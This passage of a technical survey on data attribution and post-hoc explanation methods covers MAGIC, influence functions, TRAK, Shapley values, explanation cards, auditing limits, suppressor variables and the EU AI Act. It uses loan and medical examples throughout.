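MAGIC did much worse on a long training run from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the derivative kept the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, no better than chance.

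The method worked again over short stretches of training. When Lee and colleagues explained only 100 training steps at a time, in a model with 152 million parameters, the typical score was between 0.86 and 0.99 at four stages of training. With a smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when they lengthened the stretch to 400 steps, but they also changed the batch size, so the length may not be the only cause.

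Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that long runs and large steps also hurt other methods that follow the course of training. These methods estimate something even narrower, the effect of leaving the example out of a single update. Many of them assume plain gradient descent, although most people train networks with the AdamW optimiser. Basing the formula on the optimiser actually used in training raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate, but only from 0.08 to 0.21 for a small digit classifier at a high learning rate.

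Even when MAGIC is accurate, its scores may apply to only one training run. Lee and colleagues compared the scores of the same blocks of text across different random seeds, batch sizes and optimisers, and found rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A loan applicant may not mind this, since the lender used only one model to refuse them, but MAGIC might have picked out entirely different past loans if the lender had shuffled its data differently. To learn how the data generally affect a model, one would have to average over many runs.

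### Groups of examples

Influence functions and MAGIC estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member. This estimate can be badly wrong. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Removing the 4 doesn't change the mean and removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5, so the estimated drop for removing both is 1.5, but the actual drop is 2. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew as they removed more examples.

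Duplicate training examples are a particular problem. Suppose the lender's data contain two identical past loans, and either is enough to make the model refuse a certain kind of applicant. Removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives both an effect of zero, although removing both would reverse the refusal. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out that lists of top-scoring examples can also be full of near-duplicates, because the scores don't account for overlap between examples.

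Tailor and colleagues propose measuring how much less certain the prediction would be without a group of examples. This accounts for overlap between examples, but it measures a change in uncertainty rather than a change in the prediction itself. In a standard statistical model of the mean with known noise, removing one of five numbers increases the uncertainty (entropy) by ½·ln(5/4), or about 0.11. The increase is the same for the 4 and the 10, even though only removing the 10 changes the mean. Tailor and colleagues intend this because they want to credit examples for reducing uncertainty, not for having unusual labels.

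Data Shapley handles duplicates by applying Shapley values to training examples instead of features. It adds the examples one at a time and averages, over random orders, how much each one improves the model. Each of the two identical loans comes first half the time, so each gets half the credit for the model learning to refuse. The axioms behind Shapley values still apply, but the exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, as Quirke and colleagues note. With just 100 past loans, that is about 10³⁰ models.

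The experiments by Lee and colleagues show how different individual and group effects can be. One type of training text consisted of worked arithmetic examples. These were over-represented both among the 5% of blocks that helped most and among the 5% that did most harm, and their average score was close to zero. Yet when the researchers left out all the worked examples for the next stage of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they left out the same amount of random text. (The worked examples had the same format as the test, which may explain part of this. The deletion also covered many more training steps than the scores did, so it isn't a direct test of them.)

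### Predicting outputs from subsets of the data

Datamodels use actual retraining instead of derivatives. Researchers train thousands of models on random subsets of the data, then fit a simple function, usually linear, that predicts an output from the list of included examples. Its coefficients show how much including each example changes the output, on average over the random subsets and training runs. The coefficients depend on the size of the subsets. If the output is a mean, for example, adding 10 to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 raises it by 1.5, but adding 10 to just 1 and 2 raises it by about 2.8.

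TRAK approximates the same kind of prediction without training thousands of models. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, which turns the problem into a logistic regression, and estimates how that regression would change without a given example. It compresses the gradients with random projections to save memory. The convex theorems may cover the regression, but they don't show that the real network would respond in the same way.

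Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, give a different kind of guarantee for TRAK. They bound how much each score can change, given a limit on how far the training distribution can shift. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they certified the order of 68.7% of pairs of training examples when they measured the shift relative to how the network's own features vary, but none when they used ordinary distance. This guarantees that TRAK's ranking is stable, which can be true even if the ranking incorrectly predicts the effects of retraining.

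### Representer points

Representer points divide a prediction exactly among the training examples. The exact result requires that the last layer of the network is linear, that its weights w carry a squared penalty, and that training has brought the gradient for these weights to zero. Let hi be the input to the last layer for example i, let Li′ be the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the model's output, and let the penalty be (λ/2)·‖w‖². Then:

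1. A zero gradient means that λw = −(1/N)·Σ Li′·hi.
2. The output for a new case with last-layer input h is w·h, so

output = Σ αi·(hi·h), where αi = −Li′/(λN).

Each training example contributes its similarity to the new case, hi·h, multiplied by a weight αi that is large if the model fits the example badly.

The contributions add up to the output, but they aren't the effects of removing the examples. With a penalty of λ = 1, the best single prediction for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 2 instead of 4. The contributions are −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.6, which add up to 2. Without the 10, the best prediction would be 1.25, so removing it lowers the prediction by 0.75, not 1.6. The decomposition also treats the rest of the network as fixed, although the training examples shaped it too.

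### Similar examples

The simplest link to the training data is a search for the examples that most resemble the current case. A lender can use it to check whether the training data includes similar applicants, but resemblance doesn't show that an example influenced the prediction. The search would return the same past loan even if the lender had left it out of training. In the example of the mean, the number closest to the prediction of 4 is the 4, and removing it leaves the mean unchanged. Removing the 10, the number farthest from the prediction, changes the mean the most.

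For language models, search is still a natural rival to influence functions, because text about a subject often did teach the model about it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared the two using a controlled experiment:

1. Choose a grammatical phenomenon or a fact, and remove the sentences that contain it from the training text.
2. Train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text.
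3. Keep only the test sentences that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. For each one, check how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores are among those removed in step 1.

The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of text. The grammatical phenomena included reflexives ("the boy hurt himself", not "herself") and words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. The test of facts used two of the larger models. One was trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on the right version of the test sentence minus its influence on the wrong one.

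They tested three approximations to influence functions. K-FAC makes the most detailed estimate of the curvature, TrackStar makes a simpler one, and GradSim ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. The text search was BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. For the 5.6-billion-token model and the Wikipedia model, the results were:

| Removed material | Target sentences in the top ten, best influence method | BM25 |
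| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("there are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Question word order ("which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negation | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest.

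BM25's perfect score for reflexives probably reflects the test's design. The right and wrong sentences differ only in a word like "himself", so the subtraction leaves a search for that word. The subtraction hurts BM25 on facts because, for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", it leaves a search for "France", which finds many sentences that don't mention Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers used only the right sentence. This test is also more realistic, because someone investigating a model's output usually has no wrong version to compare it with. With only the right sentence, influence functions found about as many target sentences as before for facts, but far fewer for reflexives and for words that need a negation.

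A sentence outside the target set may still be relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues found that, for grammar, most of the top-ranked sentences outside the target set had some indirect connection of this kind. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

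The experiment also gives more certainty about groups than about individual sentences. Removing all the sentences with words that need a negation lowered the largest model's accuracy on those words from 86% to 54%, so the sentences clearly mattered as a group, but this doesn't show that any single one did. Facts were harder to isolate even as a group. On facts with enough support in the training text, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% for Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. Only 52 and 261 facts, respectively, passed the test in step 3, and the researchers trained each model with a single random seed.

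## Checking an explanation that someone else supplies

The theorems so far are about methods, such as Shapley values with a particular baseline or LIME with a particular bandwidth. They help someone who runs the method or can see how it was run. An applicant refused a loan usually gets only the output, perhaps a letter listing the features that counted against them. They can't tell which baseline the lender used, or whether the lender ran the method at all.

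### What the provider chooses

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan may expect the customer to contest the decision as discriminatory, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. People eventually stop trusting someone who keeps giving false explanations, but a loan applicant may receive only one letter and so have no earlier explanations to judge the bank by.

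The bank doesn't have to lie, because it chooses the method, the settings, the reference data and the model. Suppose a refused applicant has an income of 0.6 and a repayment record of 0.8, so the credit score x1·x2² is 0.384, below the cut-off of 0.5. The lender can compute exact Shapley values using either of two approved customers as the baseline:

| Baseline customer | Their score | Income | Repayment record |
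| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.6, 1) | 0.600 | 0 | −0.216 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.640 | −0.256 | 0 |

Both rows satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. A lender that would rather not discuss income can simply use the first.

Experiments by Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom there is to choose an explanation on real data. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ a lot even when their predictions agreed. An examiner would find it hard to argue that a bank should have used one of two equally accurate models rather than the other. Researchers have also shown that one can build models whose explanations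 mislead people about the models' behavior.

A regulator could remove some of these choices by prescribing the method, settings and reference data, though the lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues rightly object that there is no uniquely correct explanation for a regulator to aim at, but a prescribed method would at least stop a lender from choosing a different baseline for each customer.

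They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner has chosen. This seems right for detecting discrimination. But they go too far in calling the explanations useless once the examiner can query the model. Applicants act on the letters they get, so it is worth knowing whether the letters are true.

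### Auditing without queries

Applicants who can't query the model could still pool their letters, perhaps with a charity's help. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many cases such a group would need. Their auditor sees only the features of n random people and the decision and explanation each person received.

They define a local explanation at x as a pair (Rx, gx), where Rx is a region containing x and gx is a simple classifier that should match f in that region. For example, the explanation "we refuse everyone with an income below £30,000 and debts above £5,000" has a region made up of all such people and a classifier that always returns a refusal. The error of an explanation is

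local loss at x = Pr[ gx(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in Rx ],

where x′ is a random person from the population. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates the share of people whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ.

A low loss is only a minimum requirement. If the region contains only the applicant, any explanation that repeats the decision they received has zero loss, but the applicant learns nothing from it.

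The number of cases needed depends mainly on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing procedure that splits the cases into two halves and tests the explanations from one half on people from the other half who fall in the same regions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs at most

1/ε2² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε1²)

cases, where ε2 is the permitted error in the estimated share and ε1 is the permitted relative error in the threshold. Suppose every region contains at least 1% of the population, γ = 0.2, ε1 = 0.5 and ε2 = 0.1. The formula gives about 10,000 cases, which is feasible for a large lender's customers. If the smallest region contains one person in a million, it gives about 100 million.

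Their lower bound shows that no cleverer procedure can avoid this problem in general. For small tolerances and any auditor, there is a model with a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is below

c0 / (ε·λ^(1 − c1·ε)),

where ε is the larger of ε1 and ε2, and c0 and c1 are constants. When ε is small, this is almost proportional to 1/λ, like the upper bound. The explanations can be as simple as a box of feature values with a single decision for everyone inside it. The population can be almost any in which some feature varies continuously.

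Combining weak evidence from many regions can also fail. Imagine one lender whose explanations are each wrong for a quarter of the people in their region, and another for whom half the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for half the people. With one test case per region, the auditor sees errors in a quarter of the tests for both lenders. But with γ = 0.3, the first lender has no bad explanations, while half of the second lender's are bad. Two test cases per region would begin to distinguish them, because the explanation is wrong on both cases 1/16 of the time for the first lender and 1/8 of the time for the second. The proof uses more elaborate versions of this example, in which even several cases per region don't distinguish the lenders.

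Regions become tiny when there are many features. With 20 independent features, a box that covers the middle half of the population on each feature contains about one person in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also construct a population that lies on three closely nested spheres, where the model refuses people on the middle sphere and approves everyone else. For anyone on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies within a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

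They conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This is stronger than their theorems, which show that some explanations with small regions are hard to audit, and they say that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features. The obstacle also applies only to auditors who can't choose their cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor who can query the model at realistic inputs inside a region needs only 185 queries to estimate that explanation's local loss to within 0.1 with 95% probability, however small the region is.

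SHAP doesn't fit this framework because its attributions come with neither a region nor a local classifier. A group of applicants who know their scores could subtract the sum of each person's attributions from that person's score and check that the result, the average prediction, is the same for everyone. But made-up attributions with the right sum would also pass this check.

### A card for a refused loan

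*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, by Günther and five colleagues, proposes that providers state which conclusions an explanation supports. In one of its examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, and suggests a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still work when she is older and earns more. She may also assume that similar applicants would get the same advice. A counterfactual explanation does not guarantee that any of these assumptions hold.

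The paper's example card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutsche Mark (DM). It advises a refused applicant with no savings to save 100 DM, and adds that:

- the advice holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account
- housing and other loans make no difference
- changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision
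- the same advice works for applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

The first three statements describe a region of stability around the counterfactual xC, a box of feature values that contains xC and within which the model approves everyone. The last describes stability around the input. In a box around the applicant x0, the model refuses everyone but would approve them all after the same change, xC − x0.

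For a decision tree, these boxes are easy to find. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same decision, so the leaf containing xC is a region of stability. Shifting that leaf back by xC − x0 and intersecting it with the applicant's own leaf gives the region around the input. In the earlier example of a score that peaks at a moderate number of credit accounts (model B), a card would show the applicant that approval holds only between 0.45 and 0.7.

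Two theorems support the design. They assume that features vary continuously and that f could be any continuous function with values between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative in the sense defined earlier, meaning that it rules out no pattern of predictions on a random sample. This is because a random sample has no chance of containing xC exactly, so for any list of predictions on the sample, some continuous function makes those predictions and also approves xC. With two or more features, the counterfactual remains uninformative even if we know that the model approves everyone who has more savings than xC and is otherwise identical, because a random sample has no chance of including such a person either.

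A counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative. The region has positive probability, so a sample may fall entirely inside it. Before the explanation, the scores there could all have been close to 0, but now the recipient knows they are at or above the cut-off. The theorem holds even for a microscopic region, so the useful part of the card is the stated size of the region.

The negative theorem doesn't apply if the recipient knows that xC is the nearest approved input, because xC is then a strong counterfactual, which is informative by itself. But the nearest approved input can't have a region of stability, because any box around it includes slightly closer inputs, which are rejected. A provider who wants to give a region must therefore recommend a change slightly larger than necessary.

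### A card for SHAP

In the other example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. On a plot of many patients' SHAP values against their ages, the values near 43 are mostly between −0.3 and −0.1, while the value for a 53-year-old is about zero. The doctor may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53.

A patient's predicted risk can fall with age even when the SHAP value for age rises, because changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features. For one patient in the study, the plot of the 50 most similar patients suggested that risk rose with age, but raising that patient's age in the model lowered the prediction. The same happens with f = x1 − 3·x1·x2, where the features are independent and average zero. When x2 = 0.5, the SHAP value for x1 is x1/4, which rises with x1, but the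 score is −x1/2, which falls because the SHAP value for x2 is −3x1/4.

In an additive model this can't happen, since each attribution depends only on its own feature. The paper extends this to models that are nearly additive in some region U. Suppose that, for every feature j,

E[ Var(φj(X) | Xj) ] ≤ ε,

where X is a random patient in U. In words, among patients with the same value of a feature, its SHAP value varies little. Then there is an additive function g with

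E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ] ≤ d²·ε.

The function g replaces each SHAP value with its average among patients in U who have the same value of that feature, then adds these averages to the model's average prediction. The error f − g is a sum of d deviations, each with a mean square of at most ε. Squaring this sum gives d² products, each with an average of at most ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the mean squared error is at most d²ε. With 10 features whose SHAP values typically deviate by 0.01, ε is 0.0001 and the typical error of g is at most 0.1.

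This is an average over the region, so it doesn't guarantee anything about one patient. The card therefore also shows an error envelope, drawn as two dotted lines on the plot. To draw the envelope for age, the software varies the age of each patient in the region while keeping everything else fixed, and records the model's predictions as a curve. It shifts each curve to pass through that patient's dot on the SHAP plot, then draws the highest and lowest values of all the curves at each age.

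The distances from a patient's dot to the two lines limit the change in that patient's prediction. Suppose the dot is at −0.22 and the lines at age 53 are at −0.05 and 0.10. Changing the age to 53 would then raise the score by 0.17 to 0.32. If the lines were at −0.50 and 0.40, the change could be from −0.28 to 0.62, so the plot wouldn't show whether the score would rise or fall. One of the paper's cards has an envelope this uninformative, and in that case the doctor should ignore the slope of the SHAP plot.

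The envelope covers only the patients whose curves went into it and only changes to one feature at a time. The region can also be broad, and in one card it includes men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl. For a question about a single patient, the doctor would do better to look at that patient's own curve, which gives the exact answer without SHAP.

The same is true of the paper's theorem on stable SHAP values. If the attributions vary by at most ε1, …, εd within a region, completeness implies that the score varies by at most the sum of these bounds. If one person in the region scores 0.7 and the bounds sum to 0.2, everyone in the region scores between 0.5 and 0.9. This makes the explanation informative, but a provider could publish the range of scores without the attributions.

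### Reading and checking a card

Nobody has yet tested whether these cards prevent misunderstandings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* leaves user studies to future work, though it cites earlier research in which people found counterfactuals with regions easier to understand. The loan card is in plain language that most applicants could probably follow. The SHAP card requires a busy doctor to interpret dotted lines on a separate plot for every feature, and the researchers hope someone will find a simpler design.

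Even the loan card contains a claim that its theorems don't support. It says the lender refused the loan "because" the applicant has no savings, but a counterfactual doesn't give the reason for a decision.

The provider also writes the card, so the conflict of interest remains. A card is easier to refute than a bare explanation, because one person in the stated region whom the current model refuses proves it wrong. Confirming a card takes more work. An auditor with query access could test random inputs from the region, and if the model approves all of 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that it refuses less than 1% of the region. Applicants who can only compare letters face the same problem as before. If the region is small, it may contain none of them.

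Explanations are also harder to provide for models other than single trees. A large forest or neural network has no single leaf that defines the region, so the provider must either prove that the model approves everyone in a box or rely on sampling. The card should state which method the provider used.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two relevant duties. Article 13, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the company that develops a high-risk AI system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it (deployers) "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply clear instructions for use.

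According to the official text on EUR-Lex, Article 86 gives affected people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

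*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed Article 13. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems in products covered by EU safety law. According to the preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment doesn't postpone, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that date as unchanged. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August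 2030. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 today, and a lender that never significantly changes its system might argue that the article will never apply.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act mentions SHAP, counterfactuals or explanation cards. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* argues that cards could help providers meet Article 13 and give deployers material for the explanations that Article 86 requires. No court or regulator has endorsed this reading of the law. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for high-risk systems. Once the EU publishes references to those standards in its Official Journal, companies that follow them will be presumed to comply.

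Bordt and colleagues read the European Commission's 2021 draft of Article 13 more narrowly, as requiring transparency about how a system works overall but not necessarily an explanation in the computer scientist's sense. The main requirement is worded almost the same in the final version, so their doubt still stands. A card also meets only part of Article 86's requirement. It can describe how the model treats an applicant, but an explanation of the system's role must also cover, for example, whether an employee reviewed the score before the bank refused the loan.

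## Questions that a model's inputs and outputs cannot settle

Even a perfect explanation card would describe only the lender's decision function f. An auditor who knew the model's output for every possible input could settle any question about f, but people also use explanations to learn about other things, such as what distinguishes borrowers who repay, or whether a program used an applicant's sex in computing its answer.

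### Useful features that are unrelated to the target

Suppose a lender wants to estimate people's salaries from their bank statements. A statement shows total deposits x1, which consist of the salary z and any money d that the person moved in from savings. It also lists these transfers separately, as x2:

x1 = z + d, x2 = d.

The best model is f = x1 − x2, deposits minus transfers, which returns the salary exactly. If transfers are unrelated to salary, they are useless on their own for estimating it, but subtracting them removes the noise from the deposits. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

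Take an applicant with a salary of £2,000 and transfers of £500, and compare them with an average customer, whose salary is also £2,000 but whose transfers are £200. The explanations look like this:

| Method | Deposits | Transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, or interventional Shapley values | +300 | −300 |
| Nearest counterfactual with an output of £2,200 | +100 | −100 |
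| Covariance of the feature with the output | Variance of salaries | 0 |

The first three rows are correct about f, but the applicant may wrongly conclude from them that people who move money out of savings tend to earn less. The counterfactual is also poor advice, because if the applicant transferred £100 less, their total deposits would fall by £100 too and the output wouldn't change.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives such results for a more general version of the example, with two classes and noise that the features only partly share. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, both kinds of SHAP and counterfactuals all assign importance to the suppressor. The paper's formula for integrated gradients is wrong (for a linear model, the attribution is the weight times the distance from the baseline),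 but its conclusion still holds. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

Tests that delete features don't expose the problem either. Deleting the transfers makes the salary estimates worse, so the tests count a large attribution to transfers as faithful.

The last row of the table is for a method called Pattern, which correctly gives transfers zero. Wilming and colleagues found a few other methods that do this, including M-plots, which show the average output among real cases that share a feature's value. All of them use data about how the features vary together.

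f alone can't show whether x2 is related to the target. Suppose another lender wants to know how much money people have left after rent, and x1 is income and x2 is rent. The best model is again x1 − x2, so every explanation computed only from f is the same as before, but now x2 is related to the target. The problem arises even though the formula is easy to read, which supports the view of Haufe and colleagues that choosing an interpretable model doesn't avoid it.

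### A formal test of correctness

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state what a correct explanation is before designing methods. They propose the *statistical association property* as one requirement. A method has this property if it gives non-zero attribution only to features that are statistically associated with the target.

They argue that many common uses of attributions depend on it. For example, a disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would adjust for age, but a doctor who saw a large attribution to age might wrongly reject the model. Or suppose a hiring test gives men five extra points for reasons unrelated to the job. A model that subtracts five points from men's results uses sex to make its output independent of sex, but an auditor who saw only the attribution to sex might suspect discrimination.

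The property seems too strict as a general requirement, though. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature is associated with the target by itself, so a method with the property must give both zero, even though together they determine the target. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time is insufficient for this reason. (Their printed example uses features of 0 and 1, for which it fails, because a feature of 0 guarantees a product of 0.)

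Looking at features together brings the suppressors back. In Martin and Haufe's main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4·(grams of carbohydrate) + 40·(1 if diabetic, otherwise 0) + noise.

In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A glucose reading of 125 then means a 99.8% chance of diabetes for someone who ate nothing, but less than 0.01% for someone who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, because the breakfast explains the reading. Shapley values therefore show that a large breakfast is evidence against diabetes. This is correct, but it does not mean that eating a large breakfast helps prevent diabetes.

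cc-Shapley measures what a feature reveals about the target after someone sets the other known features by hand. If someone sets the glucose level, it no longer carries any information about diabetes or breakfast, so breakfast gets an attribution of zero. The method requires a causal diagram of how the data arise, which generally cannot be determined from either f or the data.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces a less demanding option, PatternLocal. It converts the weights of a local surrogate into a description of how the features vary with the output. On a benchmark with known answers, it assigned less importance to suppressors than other methods did.

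It is unclear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

### True to the model or true to the data

One could reply that the attributions of +300 and −300 were not meant to describe salaries in general. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that explaining the model or explaining the data can be the right aim, depending on the application. They recommend interventional Shapley values for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the lender's model, and conditional Shapley values for a biologist, who wants to know about genes.

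For the borrower, they trained a logistic regression on real loans and replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This follows almost directly from the formula, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average. For the biologist, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They found more of the 40 with conditional values than with interventional ones.

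Conditional values don't solve the salary problem, however. Suppose salaries and transfers follow bell curves with the same spread. The applicant's deposits are £300 above average, so someone who knew only the deposits would attribute half of the excess to salary and guess £2,150. Someone who knew only the transfers would guess the average, £2,000, and someone who knew both would get the correct figure, also £2,000. Revealing the transfers first leaves the estimate unchanged, and revealing them after the deposits lowers it by £150, so their Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is −£75. Unlike the target in the gene simulation, which the features determined, salary helps determine one of the features, the deposits.

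Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work out when a summary of a model does estimate a property of the data. They separate auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and their conditions apply to the second aim:

- It must be possible to calculate the answer from the best possible predictor, together with knowledge of how the features are distributed.
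- A small change in the model must produce only a small change in the summary, so that a nearly optimal model gives a nearly correct answer.
- The inputs used to probe the model must be realistic.
- Researchers must estimate the error from the model's imperfections as well as the error from using a finite sample.

Their example uses a neural network that predicts Portuguese students' maths grades from many features. The question is how the average maths grade depends on the grade in Portuguese. If m(X) is the best prediction from all the features, then

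E[maths grade | Portuguese grade] = E[ m(X) | Portuguese grade ],

so one can average the network's predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade. The estimate was fairly precise for grades from 8 to 17 (out of 20), but not outside that range, where there were few students. Even that precision depends on an assumption nobody can test, that the training procedure finds the best predictor on average.

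The same calculation works for salaries. Among people with the same transfers, the average of x1 − x2 is the average salary. This average is the same at every level of transfers, so it correctly shows no relation between salaries and transfers. If the lender had trained a worse model, x1 − x2/2, the average would rise by 50p for every pound of transfers, which would wrongly suggest that people who move more money earn more.

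Anyone with the true salaries could check the relation directly, without the model. Freiesleben and colleagues think their approach is mainly useful when features are plentiful but the target is hard to measure. They also stress that an ordinary predictive model captures only associations, so a causal conclusion needs further assumptions.

### Rankings across equally good models

Even if a model is nearly optimal, other models may be just as good and use the features differently. Let x1 and x2 have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the target be x1 + x2. The models

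1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 and 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2

have the same mean squared error, 0.5·(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.99 this is only 0.005, so both are excellent models, but they disagree about which feature matters more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this into a theorem about rankings of features by a global importance score φj(f), such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values. Three properties seem desirable:

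- *Faithful:* feature j ranks above feature k whenever φj(f) > φk(f).
- *Stable:* the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- *Complete:* for every pair of features, one ranks above the other. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

The theorem assumes the *Rashomon property*, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives j the higher score and some other model gives it to k. No ranking can then have all three properties. The proof is short:

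1. Take two features j and k from the same group. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k.
2. By stability, j ranks above k for every model.
3. By the Rashomon property, some model f′ has φk(f′) > φj(f′).
4. By faithfulness, k must rank above j for f′, which contradicts step 2.

The last step also needs the rule that two features can't each rank above the other. Without it, a "ranking" that put every feature above every other would satisfy all three definitions.

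The proof relies almost entirely on the Rashomon property and doesn't use correlation. The paper's main argument for the property is symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the population unchanged, and the model class allows the swap, then swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with their importance scores reversed. This argument also works for uncorrelated features, although the paper lists zero correlation as a way to escape the theorem. In the example, 1.01·x1 + 0.99·x2 and 0.99·x1 + 1.01·x2 are both nearly perfect models when ρ is zero. Correlation allows two models to differ greatly in importance scores while remaining almost equally accurate.

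Real features are rarely interchangeable. Income and the ratio of debts to income may be strongly correlated, but if one predicts repayment better, every good model may rank it higher, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to the pair. The paper also argues more broadly that standard training makes the Rashomon property inevitable for symmetric features, but this argument relies on a step that the paper describes as informal.

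Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified that the theorem follows from the Rashomon property alone. Other results in the paper rest on additional axioms about how models behave. For these, the check shows that the results follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms fit real models. For example, the axioms for boosted trees imply that one of two equally useful features gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the ratios measured in simulations were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

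### What averaging gains and loses

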